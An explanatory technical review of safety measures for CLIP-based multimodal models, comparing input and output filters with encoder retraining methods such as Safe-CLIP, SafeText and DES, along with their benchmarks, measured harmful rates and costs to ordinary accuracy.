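# Retraining the Encoder or Filtering Inputs and Outputs: Safety in Multimodal Models and Its Effect on Generalisation

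## Shared encoders and the points where safety can be enforced

Multimodal models are machine-learning systems that handle images and text together. Some generate images from written descriptions, some answer questions about photographs, and some search large image collections for the picture that best fits a phrase. Developers train them on enormous numbers of captioned images from the web, including pornography and gore. The models can produce or return such material, sometimes when the user did not ask for it.

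There are two main ways to make a multimodal model safer. A developer can retrain the encoder, the part of the model that turns an input into numbers, so that it no longer represents harmful content distinctly. Or the developer can leave the model unchanged and add separate classifiers that check the request and the result. A smaller group of methods reads or adjusts the model's internal numbers without retraining. Most of the measured evidence on all these methods concerns sexual and violent imagery in systems built on OpenAI's CLIP, and there is much less on other harms or architectures.

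### How CLIP works

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input. Both encoders share the same embedding space, and inputs with similar meanings get nearby embeddings, so the embedding of a dog photograph is close to that of the words "a photo of a dog". Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the pair on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*.

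"Near" means high cosine similarity. For two embeddings $u$ and $v$,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training works on batches of $N$ images with their captions. The encoders compute image embeddings $v_1,\dots,v_N$ and text embeddings $t_1,\dots,t_N$, and then the cosine of every image with every caption, $N^2$ numbers in all. Only $N$ of these belong to true pairs. The training loss, InfoNCE, turns the grid into a set of multiple-choice questions: which of the $N$ captions goes with this image, and which of the $N$ images goes with this caption?

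$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\cos(v_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\cos(v_i,t_j)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\cos(v_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\cos(v_j,t_i)/\tau}}\right]$$

Each fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, and the loss approaches zero as those probabilities approach one. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much a small difference in cosine affects these probabilities. Suppose the right caption has a cosine of 0.30 with an image and a wrong one has 0.20. The right caption then gets about 2.7 times the weight of the wrong one at $\tau=0.1$ and about 22,000 times at $\tau=0.01$.

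The formula has no term for harm, so a pornographic photograph with an accurate caption is as good a training pair as an accurately captioned photograph of a bridge. Training pushes the encoders to represent both faithfully.

The same encoders can classify images without further training. The text encoder embeds a short sentence containing each class name, and the predicted class is the one whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's embedding. The accuracy of this method is called zero-shot accuracy. CLIP reached 76.2% on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 object classes, without using any of its labelled training examples. A fall in zero-shot accuracy is the usual sign that a safety measure has damaged an encoder.

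### Why web data causes the problem

Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, was trained on a web collection of more than 2.3 billion English image–text pairs. The collection's makers had labelled the inappropriate images, but Stable Diffusion's developers kept them. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) shows that the model learned from this data to associate an innocent phrase, "japanese body", with nudity. Of the 100 images in the collection closest to the phrase by CLIP embedding, 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across 50 countries. When Stable Diffusion was given the same phrase, more than 75% of the images it generated were nudes, compared with an average of 35% across the 50 countries.

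Cleaning the data before training has done little to make CLIP safer at this scale. In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) compared the original model with a CLIP model trained on DataComp, a dataset filtered to remove sexual and other unsafe content. They had both models use unsafe captions to search a pool of ordinary, nude and pornographic images. The original returned an unsafe image first for 57.1% of queries, and the model trained on filtered data did so for 55.6%.

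### One request and one photograph

Many systems reuse CLIP's encoders instead of training their own. Stable Diffusion's official model card on Hugging Face, *stable diffusion v1 1*, lists a "fixed, pretrained text encoder (CLIP ViT-L/14)", where ViT-L/14 is one size of CLIP. Version 1.4, which most safety researchers test, uses the same encoder.

Suppose a user types "a bloody street fight" into a service that runs it. An input filter, if the service has one, reads the words first and may refuse them. Otherwise the software splits the prompt into tokens, adds markers for its start and end, and pads it to a fixed length. The text encoder turns the result into a matrix $C$ with one row per token. Drawing starts from random noise, from which a network called the U-Net removes a little at a time, typically over some 50 steps. At each layer $\ell$, as *SPQR* (2025) sets out the pipeline, the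 U-Net updates its activations by cross-attention,

$$h_{\ell+1}=h_\ell+A_\ell V_\ell,$$

where $V_\ell$ carries the content of the prompt's tokens and $A_\ell$ holds weights for how much each token matters to each part of the picture. The U-Net also estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGuider*, write this as

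$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(z_t)+\eta\,\bigl(\epsilon(z_t,c)-\epsilon(z_t)\bigr),$$

with $z_t$ the unfinished picture at step $t$, $c$ the prompt's embeddings and $\eta$ usually 7.5. A decoder turns the result into pixels, and an output filter can inspect it before the user does.

The reason for retraining the encoder is that the U-Net receives only the encoder's output, $C$, and not the words of the prompt. If the retrained encoder maps "a bloody street fight" to the embedding that "people in a street" used to have, the U-Net generates an image of people in a street.

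LLaVA, an open assistant that answers questions about pictures, works in the other direction, from image to text, and takes its image encoder from CLIP. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the original design. The encoder turns a photograph into a grid of features $Z_v$, and a trained projection matrix $W$ converts these into $H_v$, a sequence of "visual tokens", each the same size as the language model's word embeddings. The language model takes these tokens and the user's question and generates an answer. The CLIP encoder stays frozen while the projection is trained (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). If someone uploads a photograph of a real killing and asks only "what does this show?", a filter on the words finds nothing wrong, but a filter on the photograph or the answer might.

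Retrieval uses both encoders and no generator. The system embeds a query, compares it with the stored embeddings of a collection, and returns the nearest items.

Stable Diffusion uses one vector per text token and LLaVA uses a grid of image features, whereas InfoNCE compares a single embedding per input. A change to the encoder that is clear in retrieval may therefore be weaker, or different, in generated pictures and text.

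### Where a measure can act

| Point | What a measure there does | In Stable Diffusion v1.4 | In LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | blocks a request before the model runs | classifier on the prompt | classifier on the photograph or question |
| Encoder | changes the embeddings, or reads them to detect harm | CLIP text encoder | CLIP image encoder |
| Generator | changes the generator's weights or its sampling | U-Net | language model |
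| Output filter | blocks a result before the user sees it | classifier on the picture | classifier on the answer |

The files of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* are divided the same way, with separate folders for the text encoder, the U-Net, the decoder and a safety checker that inspects finished pictures. This separation makes a safer encoder easy to install, but it also lets anyone running a private copy restore the old encoder or leave out the checker.

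Qi and colleagues divide defences into internal ones, which alter the model, and external ones, which are filters. According to them, internal defences distort images even for harmless prompts, while external ones leave the user with a refusal or a black image. However, their internal category combines changes to the encoder with changes to the generator. An encoder change carries over to every system that uses that encoder, whereas a generator change helps only that generator and can't be applied to retrieval, which doesn't use one.

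Generator-side edits are still a useful comparison, because researchers test them on the same prompts. Concept erasure retrains parts of the U-Net so that it can no longer draw, say, nudity. Safety guidance, the method that Schramowski and colleagues introduced, leaves the weights alone and changes the sampling. It takes a fixed list of harms in words ("hate, harassment, violence, suffering" and so on), estimates the noise a third time with that list as the prompt, and subtracts a term $\gamma$ that steers the picture away from it:

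$$\bar\epsilon=\epsilon(z_t)+s_g\bigl(\epsilon(z_t,c_p)-\epsilon(z_t)-\gamma\bigr).$$

Here $c_p$ is the user's prompt, and $s_g$ has the same role as $\eta$ above. The term $\gamma$ is zero wherever the picture is already far enough from the listed harms, so harmless parts should change little.

### What "generalisation" means

Generalisation covers three questions. The first is whether the model still does its ordinary work after the safety measure is applied, such as classifying dogs, finding the right holiday photograph, or drawing three vases when the prompt asks for three. The second is whether the measure works for harms or datasets that its training did not include. An encoder trained on synthetic captions about nudity might do nothing about real users' prompts, or about drug use. The third is whether the measure works in other downstream systems without retraining them.

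Success at one of these doesn't imply success at another. For example, an encoder that gave every input the same embedding would be safe against every harm and in every system, but it would be useless because it couldn't distinguish one input from another.

The case for retraining encoders depends heavily on being able to reuse a safer encoder across systems. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldCLIP*, argue that such an encoder can benefit several systems at once, since nobody has to modify each generator separately. However, it can be reused only in systems that share the same encoder variant. Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor to version 1.4, has a second, bigger CLIP text encoder, so the team had to train a safe version of that one too. For LLaVA, they chose a release built on ViT-L/14 because other LLaVA models use a CLIP variant for higher-resolution images that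 is incompatible with their encoder. Filters that read plain text or finished images do not have this restriction.

### How researchers measure safety and usefulness

The most common test of safety in text-to-image models is I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), which Schramowski and colleagues published along with safety guidance. They searched Lexica, a public gallery of Stable Diffusion pictures, for 26 keywords and phrases and collected the prompts behind up to 250 pictures for each. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Many of the prompts read as innocuous because the researchers selected them based on the pictures. Stable Diffusion still produced inappropriate images between 34% and 52% of the time, depending on the category. An automatic toxicity scorer marked only 1.5%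 of the prompts as toxic, so a filter that looks for bad words would miss most of the prompts that produce such images.

Those percentages are harmful rates, the share of generated or retrieved items that a safety classifier marks as harmful. For I2P, researchers usually combine two classifiers, NudeNet for nudity and Q16 for a wider range of disturbing content, and count an image as harmful if either flags it. The rate depends heavily on the choice of classifier. In the ShieldCLIP experiments, Poppi and colleagues measured a harmful rate of 38.1% for unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.4 on I2P with NudeNet and Q16. For the same images, the rate was 24.8% with LlavaGuard, a moderation model that judges pictures against a written policy. The worst category also differs between the two methods. Sexual prompts scored 24.1% with NudeNet and Q16 and 44.7% with LlavaGuard, while "shocking" prompts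 scored 50.8% and 28.0%. Harmful rates from different papers are therefore comparable only when the classifiers match.

Classifiers also flag some harmless pictures, and the share of harmless pictures they flag is the false positive rate. Schramowski and colleagues put this rate at roughly 9% for their combined classifier. Their strongest safety guidance reduced the measured rate of harmful pictures from 39% to about the same level, so much of what remained may be false alarms. The ShieldCLIP encoder later scored 3.5% on I2P with the same two classifiers, so 9% isn't a fixed floor. Its pictures presumably set off fewer false alarms. When the classifier is itself the safeguard, false positives cause over-blocking, the refusal of content that the policy allows.

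Attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts, meaning those built to get past a safeguard, that still yield harmful output.

Recall at $k$ measures the usefulness of retrieval as the share of queries for which the right item is among the top $k$ results. In the Safe-CLIP paper, Poppi and colleagues report that on 5,000 harmless test pairs, the original CLIP ranked the right image first for 36.8% of captions and in the top ten for 71.6%.

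Generated pictures are harder to score. FID compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of a set of real ones:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\bigr),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of image features for the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) sets. Lower is better. FID measures how realistic the set is and takes no account of prompts at all. CLIPScore does: it is the cosine between the CLIP embeddings of a picture and its prompt, usually multiplied by 100. But one number for the whole picture can hide a wrong colour or a missing object.

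TIFA checks such details with about 4,000 prompts and more than 25,000 questions about what the prompts specify (how many vases? what colour is the beak?), which a vision-language model answers from the generated pictures. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much TIFA can differ from the usual measures. It reports tests of DES, a method that retrains Stable Diffusion's text encoder. DES had a slightly better FID than the original model (16.23 against 17.23) and a CLIPScore only a point lower (25.5 against 26.5), so by those measures the retraining had done almost no harm. But its TIFA score was 71.6 against the original's 76.3, and on questions about food it scored 71.1 against 84.1. TIFA scores will include the vision-language model's mistakes, but they do measure whether the picture contains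 what the user asked for.

### Systems that no longer use a CLIP text encoder

Designers of newer image generators have largely moved away from CLIP for encoding text. Stable Diffusion 3 combines CLIP with T5-XXL, an encoder trained only on text, and FLUX.1 takes its main text signal from T5 and a supplementary one from CLIP, as *FullFlow* (2026) describes. FLUX.2 uses Mistral, a language model of about 24 billion parameters, according to *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026). *SeFi-Image* (2026) uses the language part of Qwen3-VL, and *Lens* (2026) uses GPT-OSS. *i1* (2026) compared a modern CLIP-style encoder with several alternatives, got better images with the T5Gemma family, and chose an encoder from that family.

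A safer CLIP text encoder would change only part of what reaches the generator in Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.1, and the later systems have no CLIP text encoder to replace. But designers still train the text encoder separately, freeze it, and pass its output to the image model, so someone could retrain a language-model encoder in a similar way. Results from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and XL cannot show whether that would work or how it would affect generalisation.

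## How an encoder is trained to ignore unsafe content

Poppi and colleagues built Safe-CLIP by fine-tuning both of CLIP's encoders, that is, training them further on new data. As far as they knew, nobody had tried to remove unsafe concepts from a CLIP-like model before, since earlier work had changed image generators. Their training moves the embeddings of unsafe inputs while keeping the embeddings of safe inputs where they were.

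### The target condition

Let $t^\star$ be an unsafe sentence and $c(t^\star)$ the same sentence with everything inappropriate taken out. If $\mathcal{T}_0$ is CLIP's original text encoder and $\mathcal{T}$ is the retrained one, the aim is

$$\mathcal{T}(t^\star)\approx\mathcal{T}(c(t^\star))\approx\mathcal{T}_0(c(t^\star)),$$

where $\approx$ means a high cosine similarity. For "a bloody street fight", the cleaned sentence might be "people in a street". Under the left half of the condition, the retrained encoder gives both sentences nearly the same embedding, so it ignores the blood and the fighting. The right half keeps that embedding where the original encoder put "people in a street". This matters because Stable Diffusion's U-Net learned to work with the original embeddings. An encoder that met only the left half could place both sentences anywhere, and the U-Net might then draw something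 unrelated to either.

Likewise, the image encoder should give a violent photograph the embedding that the original encoder would give to a harmless version of the scene.

Training needs only examples of unsafe inputs paired with safe versions, so nobody has to write the cleaning function $c$. Poppi and colleagues made a dataset of such pairs.

### The ViSU dataset

ViSU (Visual Safe-Unsafe) has 165,000 training examples. Each contains a safe image, its caption, an unsafe caption and an unsafe image. The unsafe caption and image are meant to show the same scene with something harmful added.

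The safe captions and images come from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. To get the unsafe captions, the team fine-tuned a language model, Llama 2, to rewrite harmless ones. They then trained it to favour rewrites that GPT-3.5 classified as unsafe and that stayed close to the original caption, as measured by CLIP similarity. An image generator turned the rewrites into pictures. The team balanced the data across twenty kinds of harm, including nudity, cruelty, theft and drug use. They have released only the text, and only to verified researchers.

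The data are noisy. Twenty people checked 1,000 of the quadruplets and judged that 89.6% of the captions and 73.2% of the images meant to be unsafe actually were. So in roughly a quarter of the examples, training moves the embedding of an image that people consider harmless. The checkers also found that the safe and unsafe captions matched in meaning 82.8% of the time.

ViSU's captions also differ from what people type into image generators. They are plain descriptions in the style of COCO, whereas I2P prompts are full of words like "realistic", "detailed" and "portrait". GPT-3.5 rated 79.1% of ViSU's unsafe captions as unsafe, but only 13.9% of I2P prompts. Training on ViSU therefore covers mostly explicit harm, with few of the innocuous-sounding prompts that still produce harmful pictures.

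### Four training losses

Each training step uses a batch of $N$ quadruplets $(v_i,t_i,v_i^\star,t_i^\star)$, where $v$ is an image, $t$ is a caption and a star marks the unsafe version. Frozen copies of the original encoders, $\mathcal{V}_0$ and $\mathcal{T}_0$, supply the target embeddings. If the targets could change, training might bring safe and unsafe embeddings together by shifting the safe ones.

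Two redirection losses deal with unsafe inputs. One pulls each unsafe embedding directly towards the original embedding of its safe partner:

$$R_{\cos}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[\cos\bigl(\mathcal{T}(t_i^\star),\mathcal{T}_0(t_i)\bigr)+\cos\bigl(\mathcal{V}(v_i^\star),\mathcal{V}_0(v_i)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The other works across images and text. Write $L(a,b)$ for the InfoNCE loss from CLIP's original training, with image embeddings $a_1,\dots,a_N$ and text embeddings $b_1,\dots,b_N$. Up to a constant factor,

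$$R_{\mathrm{con}}=L\bigl(\mathcal{V}_0(v),\mathcal{T}(t^\star)\bigr)+L\bigl(\mathcal{V}(v^\star),\mathcal{T}_0(t)\bigr).$$

The first term uses CLIP's multiple-choice questions with unsafe captions in place of safe ones. The right answer for a photograph of people in a street is "a bloody street fight". The second term does the same with unsafe images and safe captions.

The two preservation losses have the same forms but use safe inputs throughout:

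$$P_{\cos}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[\cos\bigl(\mathcal{T}(t_i),\mathcal{T}_0(t_i)\bigr)+\cos\bigl(\mathcal{V}(v_i),\mathcal{V}_0(v_i)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

$$P_{\mathrm{con}}=L\bigl(\mathcal{V}_0(v),\mathcal{T}(t)\bigr)+L\bigl(\mathcal{V}(v),\mathcal{T}_0(t)\bigr).$$

Training minimises a weighted sum of all four.

Each loss addresses a different failure. InfoNCE depends only on which match is closest and by how much, so without $R_{\cos}$ an unsafe embedding could drift away from its target. This drift might not affect a search, but it would affect an image generator, which uses the embedding itself. The cosine loss is computed on one pair at a time, so $R_{\mathrm{con}}$ is needed to penalise an unsafe caption that ends up closer to the wrong photograph than to the right one.

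The preservation losses are necessary because the same weights process every input. Changing them to move the embedding of "blood on the pavement" may also move the embedding of "blood oranges". $P_{\cos}$ keeps each safe embedding in place, and $P_{\mathrm{con}}$ keeps safe images matched with their own captions. Poppi and colleagues expected the encoders to lose both properties if trained with redirection alone.

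Safe-CLIP was compared with two reduced versions, one trained without the two redirection losses and the other without the two cosine losses. In the first test, each unsafe caption was used to search a pool of safe and unsafe images for the safe image from its own quadruplet. The original CLIP ranked that image first for 2.0% of captions, and Safe-CLIP for 8.0%. Without the redirection losses the score was 1.6%, so further training on safe data does not improve safety by itself. Without the cosine losses it was 8.2%, no worse than the full method. However, when unsafe images were used to search for safe captions, dropping the cosine losses reduced the score from 19.1% to 13.7%, and for harmless images it fell from 45.3% to 41.5%. No version left out just one loss, so these results cannot separate the effect of $R_{\cos}$ from that of $P_{\cos}$.

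Even a perfect encoder could not score very high on this test, where Safe-CLIP scored 8.0% and 19.1%. If the target condition held exactly, a safe caption and its unsafe partner would have the same embedding, and a search could only choose between them at random. The best possible score would then be about half the score on harmless data, or about 23% for image queries, which is not far above Safe-CLIP's 19.1%.

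### Retrieval with real images

ViSU's unsafe images are synthetic, so Poppi and colleagues also tested the encoders on real ones, taking 1,000 images from each of three sources. The training data of the NudeNet classifier and a public list of pornographic web addresses ("NSFW URLs") provided images of nudity and pornography. The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID) provided photographs of such things as physical harm and discrimination.

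The test used unsafe ViSU captions as queries to search a pool of the unsafe images and 10,000 random web images. It also used the unsafe images as queries to search a pool of unsafe captions and 10,000 random web captions. The table gives the percentage of searches whose first result was unsafe.

| Source of images | Caption finds image: CLIP | Caption finds image: Safe-CLIP | Image finds caption: CLIP | Image finds caption: Safe-CLIP |
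|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 57.1 | 8.4 | 65.6 | 28.8 |
| NSFW URLs | 55.2 | 9.8 | 57.4 | 24.7 |
| SMID | 47.8 | 16.7 | 41.4 | 34.5 |

Safe-CLIP does much better on nudity than on the broader harms in SMID. In their summary, Poppi and colleagues report drops of more than 45 points for retrieved images and more than 30 for retrieved text in all three settings, but on SMID the drops are 31 points for images and 7 for text.

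It also does better when the query is a caption. The captions in this test come from the same language model as the training captions, but the photographs are unlike the generated images in ViSU. That probably explains much of the gap, because the image encoder came close to the best possible score on ViSU's test images. A caption search can also succeed when the image encoder has failed. If the text encoder moves the query to "a woman on a bed", a nude photograph that still has its old embedding is no longer the nearest item.

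The target condition could also cause a search engine to return unsafe images for harmless searches. If the image encoder works as intended, it gives a nude photograph of a woman on a bed the embedding of a clothed one. Poppi and colleagues ran harmless queries only against harmless pools, so their results don't show how often a harmless search would return an unsafe image. A search engine with a Safe-CLIP encoder would still need to keep unsafe images out of its collection or filter its results.

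### One encoder in several systems

The main argument for retraining the encoder is that it can then be reused in different systems. Poppi and colleagues tested this by putting Safe-CLIP's encoders into Stable Diffusion v1.4 and LLaVA without training either system further.

The Safe-CLIP paper replaced Stable Diffusion's text encoder, generated five images per prompt and measured the rate of harmful images with NudeNet and Q16. The rate fell from 26.2% to 3.6% on unsafe ViSU captions and from 35.7% to 22.2% on I2P. Both tests used the same generator and encoder, so the difference between the two reductions must come from the prompts. I2P is the better guide to how Safe-CLIP would perform in use, because its prompts come from real users, while ViSU's test captions resemble its training captions.

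Some methods that act on the generator did better than Safe-CLIP on I2P. The strongest setting of safety guidance had a harmful rate of 13.5% with the original encoder, and adding Safe-CLIP reduced this only to 13.0%. At the medium setting, adding Safe-CLIP left the average almost unchanged and raised the rate for sexual prompts from 8.9% to 11.9%. Safe-CLIP did better than ESD, though, a concept-erasure method applied here to nudity. ESD's harmful rate was 30.1% overall and 17.7% on sexual prompts, where Safe-CLIP's was 15.9%. On these figures, someone who only wanted to make Stable Diffusion safer would have little reason to choose Safe-CLIP over strong safety guidance.

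But safety guidance cannot be applied to LLaVA, which doesn't generate images. Poppi and colleagues gave LLaVA the Safe-CLIP image encoder and asked it to describe the real unsafe photographs, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each description was unsafe. The share of unsafe descriptions fell from 62.6% to 26.7% on the NudeNet images, from 46.8% to 19.4% on the NSFW URLs and from 22.2% to 11.7% on SMID. All four losses apply only to the single embedding of the whole image, but training evidently also changed the grid of features that LLaVA uses.

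An encoder trained this way may match an unsafe image with a description that is safe but wrong. In the retrieval tests, the original encoder matched one explicit photograph with a caption about sex work, while Safe-CLIP matched it with "Harley Davidson belt inspection". Such errors follow from the target condition, which requires the encoder to represent a scene that isn't in the photograph. They may be acceptable in an image generator, where the user gets a harmless picture, but are less acceptable in an assistant that someone uses to find out what a photograph shows. They would also make the encoder unsuitable for a moderator who needs to know that a photograph is violent.

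The training method also works on other CLIP variants, although a retrained encoder does not transfer between them. Poppi and colleagues applied the method to a higher-resolution version of CLIP and to a larger open model, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, and repeated the caption searches on NudeNet images. The share of unsafe first results fell from 56.0% to 10.4% for the higher-resolution CLIP and from 61.8% to 6.7% for OpenCLIP.

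Safe-CLIP has lower zero-shot accuracy than the original CLIP, and every system that adopts it as an encoder inherits whatever damage caused the drop. Later methods, including SafeR-CLIP and ShieldCLIP, change the training to recover some of the lost accuracy.

### SafeText: moving unsafe prompts anywhere else

Safe-CLIP needs a safe partner for every unsafe example. Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, do without one. They retrain only the text encoder, and their method specifies where an unsafe prompt's embedding should not be, without choosing a new place for it. With $p$ for a prompt, they minimise

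$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}\bigl\lVert\mathcal{T}(p)-\mathcal{T}_0(p)\bigr\rVert+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}\bigl|\cos\bigl(\mathcal{T}(p),\mathcal{T}_0(p)\bigr)\bigr|,$$

with $\lambda=0.2$. The first term is a preservation loss, the average distance that safe embeddings have moved. The second is smallest when an unsafe prompt's new embedding is at right angles to its old one. Hu and colleagues also tried pushing the new embedding to point the opposite way, which worked less well.

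They chose cosine for unsafe prompts and distance for safe ones based on a small experiment. They took embeddings from the unmodified encoder and either rotated or lengthened each one by a fixed amount. For unsafe prompts, rotation removed 99.3% of the nudity in the resulting pictures, while lengthening removed only 35.7%. For safe prompts, both changes altered the picture a great deal. Training therefore has to change the direction of unsafe embeddings and preserve both the direction and the length of safe ones.

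The training data were 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts from Civitai, a site where people share prompts for image generators. Hu and colleagues generated images with Stable Diffusion v1.4 before and after retraining the encoder, using the same prompts and starting noise, and counted exposed body parts with NudeNet. On four sets of unsafe prompts, which people had written or a model had produced by captioning explicit images, the count fell by between 98.7% and 99.4% on average. On five other image generators, it fell by at least 90.2%.

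SafeText changed the pictures for safe prompts fairly little. Hu and colleagues measured the change with LPIPS, a score for how different two pictures look, where 0 means identical. SafeText scored about 0.21, and the six methods they compared it with scored between 0.50 and 0.67. One of the six, AdvUnlearn, also retrains the text encoder, but it checks the U-Net's noise estimates during training, while SafeText uses no information about the U-Net. Hu and colleagues did not include Safe-CLIP in the comparison, and they measured only nudity, so their results don't cover violence or other harms.

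### DES: moving unsafe prompts far away

*Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung, 2025) presents DES ("Distorting Embedding Space"), the method behind the TIFA results described earlier. DES also retrains only the text encoder. Like Safe-CLIP, it gives each unsafe prompt a specific safe target, but it picks the target least similar to the prompt.

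The procedure starts with the original embeddings of 6,911 unsafe prompts and as many safe ones, all from the sexual category of a public dataset. For each unsafe embedding $u_i$, it finds the safe embedding $s_i^*$ with the lowest cosine similarity. Ahn and Jung noticed that even these safe embeddings had a positive similarity to $n$, the embedding of the word "nudity". They therefore subtract that direction to get the final target:

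$$t_i=s_i^*-\alpha\frac{n}{\lVert n\rVert},\qquad \alpha=200.$$

Training then combines three losses. In what follows, a tilde marks an embedding from the encoder in training, and $B$ is the batch size. The redirection loss moves unsafe prompts to their targets:

$$L_u=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\bigl(1-\cos(\tilde u_i,t_i)\bigr).$$

The preservation loss compares each safe embedding with its original twice, once as it is and once with the "nudity" direction added:

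$$L_s=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Bigl[\bigl(1-\cos(\tilde s_i,s_i)\bigr)+\Bigl(1-\cos\Bigl(\tilde s_i+\alpha\frac{n}{\lVert n\rVert},\,s_i\Bigr)\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

Adding that direction changes an embedding unrelated to nudity more than one that already points partly that way, so the loss is larger for the unrelated prompt. Ahn and Jung intend this to constrain the embeddings of clearly safe prompts more tightly than those of borderline ones. The third loss, $L_n=1-\cos(\tilde n,e_0)$, trains the encoder to give the word "nudity" the embedding of an empty prompt, $e_0$, so that the word carries no meaning for the generator. The total loss is $0.3\,L_s+0.7\,(L_u+L_n)$. Training Stable Diffusion's encoder takes about 90 seconds.

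NudeNet found 851 body parts in the pictures that unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.5 generated from I2P prompts, compared with 404 with Safe-CLIP and 16 with DES. All but one of the 16 were feet, bellies and armpits. To cover other harms, Ahn and Jung added 8,931 prompt pairs about violence and illegal activity and replaced "nudity" in $L_n$ with "nudity, blood, politics". The average harmful rate over the six non-sexual I2P categories, measured with Q16, fell from 30.1% to 1.9%. Rates also fell for hate, self-harm and harassment, which the extra training pairs did not cover by name.

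Ahn and Jung also applied DES to text encoders other than CLIP's, separately retraining each text encoder in several newer generators, including T5-XXL in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. On I2P, the share of pictures with nudity fell from 33.8% to 11.9% for FLUX.1, but only from 26.0% to 20.9% for Stable Diffusion 3. Retraining can therefore work on a T5 encoder, though with uneven results. On their hardware, one pass through the data also took much longer for T5-XXL (160 minutes) than for the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.5 (45 seconds).

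### How the targets compare

| | Safe-CLIP | SafeText | DES |
|---|---|---|---|
| New embedding of an unsafe prompt | that of its own cleaned version | any at right angles to the old one | that of the least similar safe prompt, minus "nudity" |
| Training data | 165,000 quadruplets, twenty kinds of harm | 60,000 unpaired prompts | 6,911 prompt pairs, sexual content |
| Encoders retrained | text and image | text | text |

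Safe-CLIP is the only one of the three designed to keep the harmless part of an unsafe request. Someone who types "a bloody street fight" should get a picture of people in a street. With DES, the same prompt might produce almost anything harmless. In one of Ahn and Jung's examples, an unsafe prompt produces a painting of a fox. SafeText's loss doesn't specify what the new picture should show.

In return, DES removes far more nudity than Safe-CLIP. Yousaf and colleagues ran several of these methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with the same settings. On I2P's sexual prompts, NudeNet flagged 34.3% of pictures from the unmodified model, 24.0% with Safe-CLIP and 1.2% with DES. It is unclear how much of this difference comes from the distance of the target, because nobody has yet trained the same encoder on the same data with only the target changed. An embedding that stays close to the original request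 may keep some of its harmful meaning, but SafeR-CLIP, which uses even nearer safe targets than Safe-CLIP, had a lower rate of 17.9%. The training data also differ. DES trained only on sexual prompts, while Safe-CLIP's examples covered twenty kinds of harm, and NudeNet detects only nudity.

The choice of target also affects whether an encoder can be reused in other systems. SafeText and DES do not change the image encoder, so they cannot change how LLaVA describes a photograph. Their text encoders could in principle be used for image search, but a query for a street fight would then return pictures unrelated to streets, and neither team tested retrieval. Safe-CLIP, whose targets preserve the safe parts of the request, provides the evidence that one safe encoder can work in several kinds of system.

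## What encoder retraining costs on ordinary tasks

How much retraining an encoder hurts performance depends on the task. Safe-CLIP is better than the original CLIP at matching everyday photographs with their captions, but much worse at telling kinds of flowers apart.

### The loss in zero-shot accuracy

Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) report in *SafeR-CLIP* that Safe-CLIP's training causes a 22% drop in zero-shot accuracy. They trained their own copy of Safe-CLIP from the published code and averaged its accuracy over eleven datasets. Five are versions of ImageNet, including sketches and unusually difficult photographs. The other six cover general objects, pet breeds, flowers, car models, human actions and textures. The original CLIP averaged 74.3% and Safe-CLIP 52.2%, so the reported 22% is a fall of 22.1 percentage points, or almost 30% in relative terms.

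The team also fine-tuned CLIP on only the safe half of ViSU, using the preservation losses and no redirection. That encoder averaged 67.3%. Fine-tuning on safe content alone therefore lowered the average by 7.0 points, almost a third of the total loss, and adding redirection lowered it by another 15.1.

ViSU's safe half probably explains the 7.0 points. Its pictures come from COCO, which shows everyday scenes that rarely require the names of flower species or car models. The contrastive preservation loss, $P_{\mathrm{con}}$, limits changes to the encoders but also trains them to match COCO pictures with COCO captions. On Flowers102, accuracy fell from 77.7% to 60.5% after safe-only training and to 43.6% with Safe-CLIP, so safe-only training accounts for about half of the total drop on that dataset.

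Retrieval, by contrast, improved. On ViSU's harmless test pairs, the original CLIP ranked the right image first for 36.8% of captions, the safe-only encoder for 54.5% and Safe-CLIP for 49.1%. The gain also appeared outside COCO, on a test that Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues built from NoCaps, a collection with many objects that COCO lacks. On that test, the original CLIP scored 69.6%, the safe-only encoder 78.9% and Safe-CLIP 76.6%. Someone who checked only harmless retrieval would conclude that safety training had improved the encoder.

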